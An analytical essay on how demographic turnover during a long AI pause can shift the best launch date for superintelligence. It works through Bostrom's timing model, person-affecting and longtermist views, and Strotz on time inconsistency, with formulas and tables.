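# Time inconsistency in compromises over the pace of AI as generations turn over

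## What is a compromise on the pace of AI, and how could it be inconsistent over time?

A compromise on the pace of AI is an agreement between people who want artificial intelligence to advance at different speeds. They disagree most sharply over superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some people want it soon, largely because it might cure diseases. Others want to wait, because they think it might kill everyone and that more years of research would make this less likely. If the agreed wait is long, say twenty or thirty years, many of the people whose interests shaped the agreement will die before it ends, and others will be born. If the parties chose the date for superintelligence because it was best for the people alive at the time, the same reasoning may favor a different date by the time it arrives.

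We can treat the deployment of superintelligence as one irreversible event, the launch. Each possible launch date then has a catastrophe risk, which is the probability that launching on that date kills everyone. Real deployment would probably be more gradual, as Bostrom (2026) grants in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but the trade-off is easier to see with a single date.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

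Delaying AI is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe falls during the delay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "safety progress", our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from "capability restraint", our ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint without safety progress postpones the risk without reducing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice throw.

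People disagree about how much time this takes. Writing for the research group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Nobody has agreed to a pause of decades, but some people who work on the question propose slowdowns long enough for births and deaths to matter.

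The drawback of waiting is that people go on dying. About 63 million people died in 2025, or more than 170,000 a day, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). A superintelligence that worked as hoped might prevent a large share of such deaths by curing diseases and perhaps by reversing ageing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sees reasons for both speed and delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but the essay calls for slower progress in AI so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

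Bostrom compares the choice to surgery. A patient with severe heart disease can have an operation that may kill her, or she can wait for a more skilful surgeon, though each day she waits adds a small risk of a fatal heart attack. The comparison captures the trade-off well, but in it the same person waits and takes the risk of the operation. In a whole population, some people who would gladly have had the operation die before it happens, and some who undergo it were born after the date was set.

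### Two ways of counting people

The weight we should give to deaths during a delay, compared with the risk of a launch, depends on whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, who in the simplest version are those who already exist. A planner with this view need not be selfish, since she may care equally about eight billion strangers, but she sees no loss when a possible person never comes to exist. An impersonal view also counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist, so human extinction is bad partly because it prevents all the lives that would have followed.

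*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) shows how much these views can differ on questions of speed. It starts with an argument for haste. Suppose that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, and that each of its roughly ten trillion stars could support ten billion people. Then every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds in place of biological humans, the figure would be about 10^29 lives per second. From this argument alone, someone who wants to maximise the total amount of good in the universe would conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

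The risk of extinction reverses the argument. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction, or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years or more, one per cent of it is at least 10 million years. An impersonal utilitarian would therefore put safety ahead of speed almost without limit, provided that the delay does improve safety.

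The person-affecting planner can't reason this way, because she leaves out nearly all of those future lives. If nobody now alive will survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life, on average, from each living person. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom estimates that it is roughly as large as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. If medicine that stops ageing might let some living people survive to enjoy those benefits, they have an enormous amount to gain, but only if the technology arrives before they die. So the planner has to balance the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. She may still favour some delay. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the best wait for existing people is typically less than ten years, though it can be longer when the starting risk is very high.

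On a simple person-affecting view, a planner deciding when to launch AI gives no weight to people who are not yet born, even though they will be particular people once they arrive. A footnote in *Astronomical Waste* gives the reason. Almost any decision large enough to affect the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so an early launch and a late one lead to different sets of people. An early launch does not make someone worse off if they would have existed only after a late one, because they never exist. Person-affecting views come in several versions, and not all of them accept this argument. On the simple version, people start to count once they are born. A girl born in year 3 of a pause does not count when the pause begins, but in year 20 she is seventeen and has as strong a claim on the planner's concern as anyone else.

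### A twenty-year pause

Suppose that governments are negotiating when to allow a launch. One group of negotiators takes the person-affecting view and calculates that year 5 would be best for the people now alive. The others are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and they want to wait until year 60. Neither group can impose its date, so they agree to pause for 20 years and then launch. This is a pacing compromise, meaning an agreement on how fast to develop advanced AI, or how long to pause, that falls between what the two sides want.

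The signing population is everyone alive on the day of the agreement, and the current population is everyone alive on whatever later date somebody reopens the question. In year 0 these are the same people, about 8.2 billion of them at the 2025 count. Ritchie and Mathieu report projections of around 135 million births a year for the next two decades, or some 2.7 billion over the pause. More than 1.2 billion people would die over the same period even if annual deaths stayed at their 2025 level, and they are likely to rise. By year 20, more than a quarter of the people alive would have been born after the agreement.

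### Plans that their makers don't follow

Economists and philosophers have studied a smaller version of this problem for decades, usually in a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence and start saving afterwards, even though she has learned nothing new since making the plan.

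As an example with invented numbers, suppose she gives a pleasure today full weight, a pleasure one year away a weight of 0.6, and a pleasure two years away a weight of 0.5. She considers giving up 100 units of enjoyment next year in exchange for 150 the year after. Today the sacrifice counts for 60 and the reward for 75, so she plans to save. A year later, the sacrifice is immediate and counts for the full 100, while the reward is a year away and counts for 90. She spends the money, even though the amounts and her attitude to waiting haven't changed.

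The economist Strotz (1955) asked, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, whether a person who picks the plan that looks best today will follow it later if he is free to reconsider and everything turns out as he expected. Strotz concluded that in general he won't. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay reduces the value of a pleasure by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 in the example above, saving wins by 96 to 80 when she makes the plan and by 120 to 100 when she has to act on it.

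A plan is time consistent if it is judged best now and will still be judged best later, as long as nothing unexpected happens in between. According to Strotz, someone who foresees her own inconsistency can either bind herself in advance, as people did when they joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, or give up on the ideal plan and choose the best of the plans she will actually carry out.

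Towards the end of the paper, Strotz moves from one person to a family, and comes close to the case of a long pause. The oldest of several brothers decides each year how to share out the income from an estate. He cares about all the brothers, but not equally. Every year the oldest dies, as everyone knew he would, and the next one takes over with his own favourites. The family's plan can therefore change each year even though nobody has learned anything. In a pacing compromise, unlike in Strotz's family, the same official could stay in post for all 20 years, but the set of people whose interests she adds up would change.

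### Three reasons to move the date

Changing an agreed date is not always inconsistent, and the most common reason for a consistent change is new evidence. If safety tests are still failing in year 15, or if doctors find a treatment for ageing that makes waiting much less harmful, a sensible planner moves the launch, and in year 0 she would have agreed to move it in those circumstances. The negotiators could even write such conditions into the agreement.

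A government's plan may also change because its values or its patience change. A government that cared only about the living might come to accept the longtermists' view, or it might grow impatient as the date approached, much as the saver does.

Turnover can move the date even when neither of these is at work, because it changes who is counted. Any demographer could have told the negotiators in year 0 roughly how many people would die and be born before year 20, so a planner who changes the date because of turnover can't claim it was unexpected. Strotz wrote of the ordinary plan-breaker that "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". This description, figurative for one person, is partly literally true of a population after twenty years. The inconsistency at issue in a long pause comes only from this turnover.

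### Same rule, different verdict

A planner can apply the same principle at every date and still be inconsistent over time. Applying one rule at every date is a separate property called time invariance. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) describes it as evaluation in "stopwatch time", where the clock restarts whenever the decision-maker considers the question and the calendar date makes no difference.

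Halevy's experiment with economics students in Vancouver shows how people can be time-consistent without being time-invariant, or the reverse. The students said how much money they would need to receive a week later to give up $100. They answered for $100 due immediately and for $100 due in four weeks, and four weeks later they answered again for $100 due immediately. Imagine a student who wants $103 if the $100 is available now, but says $101 will be enough when the choice is four weeks off. If she asks for $103 again four weeks later, she is time-invariant because she treats "now" the same way on both occasions, but time-inconsistent because she has changed her answer about that week. If she keeps to $101, she is time-consistent but not time-invariant. More than half of Halevy's subjects were time-consistent, and around a quarter of those gave answers that were not time-invariant.

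Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, think that whether to expect time consistency or time invariance of a society depends on whether its members stay the same. They imagine twins who share an inheritance equally. Ten years later, one has squandered most of her half and the other has been careful. A planner who applied the equal-shares rule afresh would take money from the careful twin, which most people would find unfair, so consistency seems the better property here. They also consider a country with an oil field that will last for generations, where the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Past and future citizens have no vote, and each generation is likely to make the decision afresh, using its own judgment. Millner and Heal are describing how such decisions tend to be made, without claiming that they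 should be made that way. A 20-year pause lies between the two cases, since most of the population that signed it is still there at the end, alongside many people who never signed.

The rule "launch on the date that is best for the people alive now" is time-invariant, but it stops being so if "alive now" is replaced with "alive in year 0", because the rule then refers to a fixed date. A planner who followed the fixed-date rule in year 20 would have to ignore the interests of everyone under 20, which most people drawn to a person-affecting view would presumably find hard to accept. A longtermist doesn't have to choose between the two rules, because she already counted the unborn in year 0 and their births don't change whom she counts.

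Two person-affecting planners, one in year 0 and one in year 20, would each want what is best for the people alive when they decide. The first planner prefers a launch in year 5, and would say that if year 20 arrives without one, the launch should happen at once. She also correctly forecasts the fall in catastrophe risk, the deaths, and the births. But the second planner is counting different people. Many of the old and sick, who had the most to lose by waiting, have died. In their place are children and young adults who have decades ahead of them even without superintelligence, and who may do better to wait for a lower risk. The second planner may therefore want to delay the launch again, even though she holds the same principle as the first and agrees with her about the facts.

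## When does a person-affecting view keep to its original date?

Turnover changes whose interests a person-affecting planner adds up, but it need not change the total. Bostrom's February 2026 working paper on optimal timing is the most detailed attempt to calculate a launch date on a person-affecting view. In its basic model, even if everyone alive died and was replaced halfway through a pause, the planner would still launch on the date she first chose. This result depends on an assumption about mortality that is false of real populations.

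### Now or never

Bostrom compares launching AI to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison, because refusing surgery is unsafe, unlike refusing to play roulette. The paper's simplest calculation therefore compares launching immediately with never launching.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the catastrophe risk, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

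This limit depends heavily on how much longer and better life would be after a successful launch. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that it shows only when launching would lengthen the average life, not what level of risk is acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, which is the purpose of a pause.

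### How long to wait

The timing model adds that possibility. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. Let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. A constant death rate m gives an average remaining life of 1/m years, so these match the 40 and 1,400 years above. Let p₀ be the catastrophe risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk in year t is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Someone alive today who knows that the launch will come in year t can then expect to live for

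E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

more years. The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years she gains if it does.

To find the best date, we can ask what one more year of waiting is worth when the current risk is p. (The figures are rates, as if nothing else changed during the year.) She gets a year of ordinary life, and the chance of a successful launch rises by rp, which is worth rp × 1,400 years to her. Against this, she has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs her m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400 years. When the risk is 50%, waiting gains about 75 years of life expectancy and costs 17.5, so she should wait. As the risk falls, the gain shrinks and the cost grows. They are equal when

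1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

and solving for p gives the risk threshold:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is above p*, it is better to wait, and if it is at or below p*, the launch should happen at once. When the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is about 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.4 years to fall to that level, so the best wait is about 9.4 years. At the threshold, the gain and the loss from waiting another year are equal, at about 28.5 years each.

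The threshold is far below 97% because the alternative to an immediate launch is now a later, safer one. If the risk starts at 50%, an immediate launch gives the average person 700 more years, compared with 40 if no launch ever happens. Waiting 9.4 years gives her about 910. Waiting 20 years, as in the compromise described earlier, gives her about 813.

The table shows the best wait for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

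| Yearly fall in risk | Risk threshold | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

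(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right-hand corner, but a reader pointed out that the formula gives 31.4.)

With a starting risk of 50%, the best launch date for existing people is earlier when safety progress is either slow or fast than when it is 10% a year. If risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of the risk. Pauses of several decades are best for existing people only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

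A longtermist can use much the same rule with a different death rate. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the danger in waiting is the background risk of other disasters, and a launch risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. In an invented example, other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and a successful launch would remove this danger. Replacing m₀ with 0.001 and m₁ with zero gives a threshold of about 0.9%. A launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year reaches this threshold after about 38 years. The two parties to a pacing compromise could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still prefer launch dates almost 30 years apart.

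### A short pause near the end

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. In a more elaborate version of the model, Bostrom separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between its arrival and its deployment. (He draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence.) Researchers can learn much more once they have the system itself to study, so risk falls very quickly at the start of the pause and then more slowly as they use up the easier improvements.

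In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, ending exactly when the fast progress does, because the threshold jumps at that point. The calculations assume that people discount the future by 3% a year and that life after the launch is twice as good. Under these assumptions, the threshold is about 12% while risk is falling by 25% a year, and about 37% once progress slows to 5%. The risk at that moment is about 20%, above the first threshold but well below the second, so waiting goes from clearly worthwhile to clearly not.

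If planners could also make AGI arrive sooner, the best plan in this scenario would be to speed it up as much as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret or military projects, and it makes no policy recommendation. I would trust the general pattern more than the exact waiting times, since nobody knows how quickly safety work would progress with a real AGI to study.

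### A new population with the same date

The threshold p* depends only on two death rates and a rate of safety progress, not on the date or on who is alive. Suppose that by year 5 of the 9.4-year wait, everyone has died and an equally large population with the same 2.5% death rate has replaced them. A planner who cares only about these new people starts from the current risk, which has fallen to about 29.5%, and decides to wait another 4.4 years. Her wait ends on the same date that the first planner chose for a completely different set of people.

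If a planner finds in year 0 that the best wait is three years, and repeats the calculation in year 1 for the people alive then, she will find that the best remaining wait is two years, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. A reader of Bostrom's post had worried that the answer would still be three years, so that a planner following the model would never launch.

The result also holds if risk falls unevenly, provided that everyone faces the same constant death rate. For any launch date t later than year s,

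E₀(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀s))/m₀ + e^(−m₀s) × Eₛ(t)

E₀(t) is the value of launch date t to someone alive in year 0, and Eₛ(t) is its value to someone alive in year s. Whichever launch date after year s the planner chooses, a person alive in year 0 expects to live the same number of years before year s and has the same chance of surviving to year s. So if one date after year s is better than another for the people alive in year 0, it is also better for the people alive in year s, even if the two groups have no one in common.

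Strotz's exception for constant discounting works in the same way. A constant death rate reduces the chance of enjoying a future benefit by the same proportion each year, just as a constant discount rate reduces its value. Adding an actual discount rate therefore moves the date without making the plan inconsistent. If ρ is the discount rate, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after the launch, the threshold in Bostrom's appendices simplifies to

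p* = (m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ))/(m₀ + ρ + r)

With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, the threshold in the main example falls to 15.1% and the wait lengthens to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is twice as good, at the same discount rate, the threshold rises to 24.7% and the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Neither launch date changes when the population changes.

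In this model, the person-affecting negotiators in a 20-year pause never change their minds. From year 9.4 onwards they want to launch immediately, but they knew in year 0 that they would want this. Any pressure they put on the agreement comes from their original disagreement with the longtermists.

New evidence can still change the launch date. Bostrom also models a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs a new safety test each time the estimated risk has fallen by another 20%. She chooses in advance a policy for responding to the results. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause. Bostrom suggests that launching in 50 years' time might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline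 would soon drop by 90%, since most people alive today could then expect to live to see the launch.

One of Bostrom's refinements does make the plan inconsistent. Most people probably don't value 1,400 years of life at 35 times the value of 40 years, so a later version of the model gives each additional year less value than the one before. It applies this diminishing value to the total a person receives from the day of the calculation onwards. In the main example, with the same discount rate and improvement in quality as before, the best wait becomes 8.4 years. But if the planner repeats the calculation at the end of that wait, she finds that she should wait about 15 months longer.

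The best launch date can change even if nobody has died or been born since the signing. In the original plan, a person killed by a failed launch in year 8.4 would have had 8.4 years of life since the signing. The new calculation restarts that person's total at zero, so a failed launch would leave them with nothing, and the first few years count most. The planner could avoid this by continuing to count from the signing, but then she would have no way to account for people born since. She could count from birth instead, but then the best date would depend on people's ages.

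### What people care about besides their own lives

The model measures only the length and quality of people's lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this leaves out almost all of their preferences except the preference for their own well-being. An existing person who cares about future generations, as Haggstrom does, has a preference that the calculation ignores. Haggstrom suspects that ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and argues that a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

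Bostrom's paper discusses concern for other living people. An old woman might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might accept an earlier one for the sake of his parents, so Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. No opposing concern offsets a wish for humanity to continue. When readers of the post made a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the paper doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. The stance could be one component of a more plausible view, and Bostrom thinks it is worth working out separately what each component implies.

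I think this is a good defence of the exercise, but it limits what we can infer about an actual negotiation. People who want an early launch will mostly have mixed motives, and even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long they would wait. Another reader of Bostrom's post recalculated the waits for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a launch after eight months is best for existing people and gives them about 1,120 more years each. If they gave up a tenth of this, they could wait 11 years.

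However, this way of caring about the future isn't time consistent. By year 11 the risk is down to about 6%, and an immediate launch would give the average person about 1,310 more years. If people are again willing to give up a tenth of what they could have, they will wait another five and a half years. A planner who reapplied the rule after each wait would never launch. Here too the death rate is constant and turnover plays no part. The date keeps moving because people give up a fixed share of whatever they could gain on the day they reconsider.

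### A population that doesn't age

In the basic model, the original launch date remains the best choice because the death rate does not rise with age. A ten-year-old and a ninety-year-old each have a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year and an average of 40 years left. Roughly one in twelve of either group would live for another century without help from AI. Someone who has waited ten years for the launch still has the same average number of years left as when she started, so replacing her with a child doesn't change the calculation.

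The assumption also gives the wrong number of deaths. An annual death rate of 2.5% among 8.2 billion people would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The actual toll of about 170,000 a day, which Bostrom also cites, is only 0.75% of the population a year. Bostrom chose the higher rate because it gives the right average remaining life. In a real population, most people have a low risk of death that rises steeply as they age, so few people die each year even though nobody has very long to live. A constant rate can't match both the number of deaths and the average remaining life. If we set m₀ at 0.75% to match the number of deaths, the average person has 133 years left.

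The choice of m₀ strongly affects the date. With m₀ at 0.75% and everything else in the main example unchanged, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 6.0% and the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20. Neither death rate gives a reliable result, since the higher one overstates deaths early in the pause and the lower one understates them later.

Bostrom recognises that the best date for a person depends on her age and health, and mentions in a footnote that people who take over the decision later may have their own reasons for delay. But his timing formulas give everyone the same death rate. In a real population, the death rate depends on the mix of old and young people, which changes during a long pause. A planner in year 20 who follows the same rule as her predecessor may therefore have to use a different death rate.

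## How far does the date slip when people age, die and are replaced?

Bostrom's formula for the risk threshold still works when the death rate changes over time, provided the planner puts in the right death rate for each date. Let h be the share of the people she counts who would die in the coming year without a launch. The threshold is then

p* = (h − m₁)/(h + r)

Here h replaces the fixed rate m₀, while r is still the rate of safety progress and m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch. The faster people are dying, the more risk is worth accepting to launch now. If risk falls by 2% a year, a population that loses 1% each year should launch once the risk is down to 31%, and one that loses 2% should launch at 48%.

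Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026) points out that an older population has a higher death rate than a younger one even if mortality at every age is the same. During a pause, the survivors of the signing population (the signers) all grow older, so their h rises every year. The current population also includes children born since the signing, few of whom are likely to die soon. These births keep its h lower than the signers', which gives it a lower threshold and a reason to wait longer.

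### A world where everyone lives to eighty

To see how much longer, suppose everyone dies on their eightieth birthday and there are equally many people of every age. The average person has 40 years left, as in Bostrom's model. Each year one person in 80 (1.25%) dies and a baby replaces them, so the current population's death rate, h, is always 1/80. After t years, the surviving signers are spread evenly between the ages of t and 80, so their death rate is 1/(80 − t), which is 1.67% after 20 years and 2.5% after 40.

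Suppose the catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year. A planner in year 0 who wants what is best for the signers picks the date when the falling risk meets their rising threshold. The two meet at 39.8% in year 11.3. If the launch happens then, the average signer can expect 734.3 more years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch.

By year 11.3, about 14% of the people alive are children whom the original planner didn't count. The death rate of the whole population is still 1.25%, which gives a threshold of 36.0%, so the risk is still too high for the population as a whole. A planner who now does what is best for everyone alive, allowing for their ageing, chooses year 14.7. By then, more children have been born, and the best date moves to year 15.8. Each postponement is about 30% as long as the one before. The postponements end near year 16.2, when the risk falls to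 36.0% and the people alive would rather launch than wait.

This slip is caused by births rather than deaths. If nobody had been born after the signing, the planner in year 11.3 would count only the surviving signers, and the original date would still be best for them. Only these survivors affected the year 0 planner's choice among the later dates, because a signer who dies in year 8 gains nothing from a launch in year 11 or year 16. In the model with a constant death rate, births made no difference either, because a newborn was as likely to die in the next year as anyone else.

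### What the slip costs the signers

A launch in year 16.2 gives the average signer 728.6 more years, 5.7 fewer than the original plan. Pausing was worth about 34 years to her, so the slip removes roughly a sixth of the benefit. She still expects about 29 years more than from an immediate launch, so the signers should prefer an unreliable pause to no pause. A binding date would be worth 5.7 years to the average signer, which is the most she should give up to get one.

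Signers differ widely from the average. Those aged over 68.7 at the signing die before either date. Those between 63.8 and 68.7, about 6% of signers, would have lived to see the original launch but die during the extra wait, losing about 840 years of life expectancy each. The remaining 80%, who are younger than 63.8, gain about 58 years each because the launch is safer. Most signers are therefore better off with the slip, even though the signers' total life expectancy falls. In reality, nobody knows exactly when they will die, so people's interests are less sharply divided.

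Strotz advised someone who foresees her own inconsistency, and can't bind herself, to choose the best of the plans that she will actually carry out. Following that advice doesn't bring the launch forward here. In year 0 the planner can launch immediately or leave the decision to her successors, who will wait until year 16.2, and the signers do better if she leaves the decision to them. For a planner in year 11.3, an immediate launch would give the people alive then 842.6 more years on average, and waiting until year 16.2 would give them 845.0. She would prefer a launch in year 14.7 to either, but she can't make her successors carry it out.

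The table repeats the calculation for other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best date for the signers | Date after replanning | Slip | Cost to the average signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 7.1 months | 7.1 months | 1 day | 2 hours |
| 20% | 50% | 3.51 years | 3.58 years | 25 days | 9.5 days |
| 50% | 10% | 13.6 years | 15.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
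| 50% | 2% | 11.3 years | 16.2 years | 4.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 2% | 26.9 years | 39.5 years | 12.5 years | 36.5 years |

The slip is roughly the planned wait multiplied by h/(h + r), though this underestimates it for very long waits such as the one in the last row. The formula gives a slip of 38% of the wait if safety progress is 2% a year, and less than 2% of the wait if risk halves every year. The date slips less in short pauses because fewer children are born during them. Fast progress also reduces the slip, because the risk soon falls from the signers' threshold to the current population's. In the second row these thresholds are 1.75% and 1.67%, and the risk falls from one to the other in 25 days.

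Sometimes the date doesn't move at all. Bostrom's 1.3-year pause after AGI arrives ends when safety progress slows abruptly from 25% a year to 5%, with the risk at about 20%. If we put the eighty-year world's death rates into that scenario, the current population's threshold jumps from 8% to 29% when progress slows. The signers' threshold is less than one percentage point higher both before and after the jump. Both groups therefore want to wait until progress slows and then launch immediately. A planner who expects such a sharp slowdown has little reason to worry about turnover.

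In a footnote about later decision-makers, Bostrom raises the possibility of a pause that never ends because the people with influence over the launch always come from an age group that benefits from waiting. In the eighty-year world, this would happen if the planner counted only people under 60 on the day she decided. They all have at least 20 years left, so she would put off the launch for at least 20 years, and her successor would do the same for a new set of people under 60. When the planner counts everyone, the old people in each new population limit how long she is willing to wait.

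### When each extra year is worth less than the last

Slippage can also come from the way a planner values a long life. In the appendix on diminishing value, Bostrom gives a total of x years of life, after adjusting for quality and discounting, a value of

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

The larger γ is, the faster the value of extra years falls. Bostrom uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 for γ, taken from studies of how people value length of life. With γ at 0.26 and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

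In the example from the constant-death-rate model, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. This planner first chooses to wait 8.4 years, then decides to wait another 15 months, because she counts only the years still to come and the first few are worth the most. Once those 15 months have passed, they no longer count either, so she adds another six or seven months, then about four, and so on.

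With this formula, the planner never quite stops postponing the launch. The value per day of a little more life grows without limit as the total approaches zero, so a short wait looks worthwhile at any risk above zero. But the waits become very short, and once the risk has fallen to 10%, in about year 15, the planner would postpone the launch by only a day or so.

This planner launches later when she can review the date more often, even though frequent reviews sound like a safeguard. If each postponement must last a full year, she postpones twice and launches in year 10.4, at a risk of about 17%. If she can postpone by a month at a time, she postpones 50 times and launches in about year 12.6, at a risk of 13%.

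Bostrom also tries an exponential formula, in which the value of the first moments of extra life is finite. With this formula, the planner in the same example starts with a date of year 7.4 and stops postponing by year 7.8. Bostrom notes that the first formula usually fits the data better, but it is hard to believe that anyone values the next afternoon as highly as that formula implies. Diminishing value seems more likely to delay the launch by some months than forever. It causes a delay even if nobody is born or dies, and turnover pushes the date later still.

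### Births and deaths in the real world

The eighty-year world has the right average remaining life, but its births and deaths are only roughly realistic. INED's *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute compiled from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), projects a 2026 world population of 8.3 billion, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. Both rates are 12.5 per 1,000 in the eighty-year world. The real population is younger and still growing.

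Even so, the share of the population born during a pause is close to what the simple world predicts.

| Length of pause | Born since the signing, UN projections | Born since the signing, eighty-year world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 5 years | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 20 years | 27% | 25% |
| 40 years | about half | 50% |

The five-year and twenty-year figures use counts from *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, a summary of the UN data. It gives 645 million children under five in 2030, out of a population of nearly 8.6 billion, and 2.613 billion people under 20 in 2050. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts the 2025 population at 8.23 billion, and Voronoi's *Projected Population Change by Country (2025-2050)* (2026) reports a projected increase of about 1.4 billion by 2050, for a total of about 9.6 billion. The forty-year share is a rougher estimate, which assumes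 that the number of people under 20 declines slowly after 2050, as the UN projects, and that most of those under 20 in 2050 are still alive twenty years later.

The death rate is less like the simple world's, because it is rising. Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, separate two influences on it. People of any age are becoming less likely to die, which lowers the overall rate, but more people are old, which raises it. For decades the first influence was stronger, and in 2019 the world death rate reached a record low of 7.5 per 1,000. The UN projects a rise to 9.5 per 1,000 by 2050, which Chang and colleagues attribute to ageing.

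*Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* similarly forecasts that the overall death rate will rise by about 28% between 2022 and 2050, although it would fall by about 26% if the mix of ages stayed the same. The share of people over 70 is expected to rise from 6.4% to 12.2%. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995.

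Ageing reduces the slip because, as the current population grows older, its death rate and its threshold rise, and it becomes willing to launch sooner. In the example where risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, with a pause that began in 2025, planners who kept reconsidering would not launch until about year 34 if the world death rate stayed at 7.7 per 1,000. If the rate instead rose steadily to 9.5 per 1,000 in 2050 and kept rising at the same pace, they would launch in about year 26.

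The surviving signers' death rate rises faster, however. Of the 9.6 billion people alive in 2050, about 3.25 billion will be under 25, which leaves 6.4 billion survivors of the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025. At 9.5 deaths per 1,000, about 91 million people would die in 2050, nearly all over 25. The signers' death rate would then be about 14 per 1,000, and their best launch date is about year 18 if the rate climbs steadily to that level. The slip is around eight years, compared with 4.9 in the eighty-year world. All the dates are later than in that world because fewer people die during each year of waiting, at least at first.

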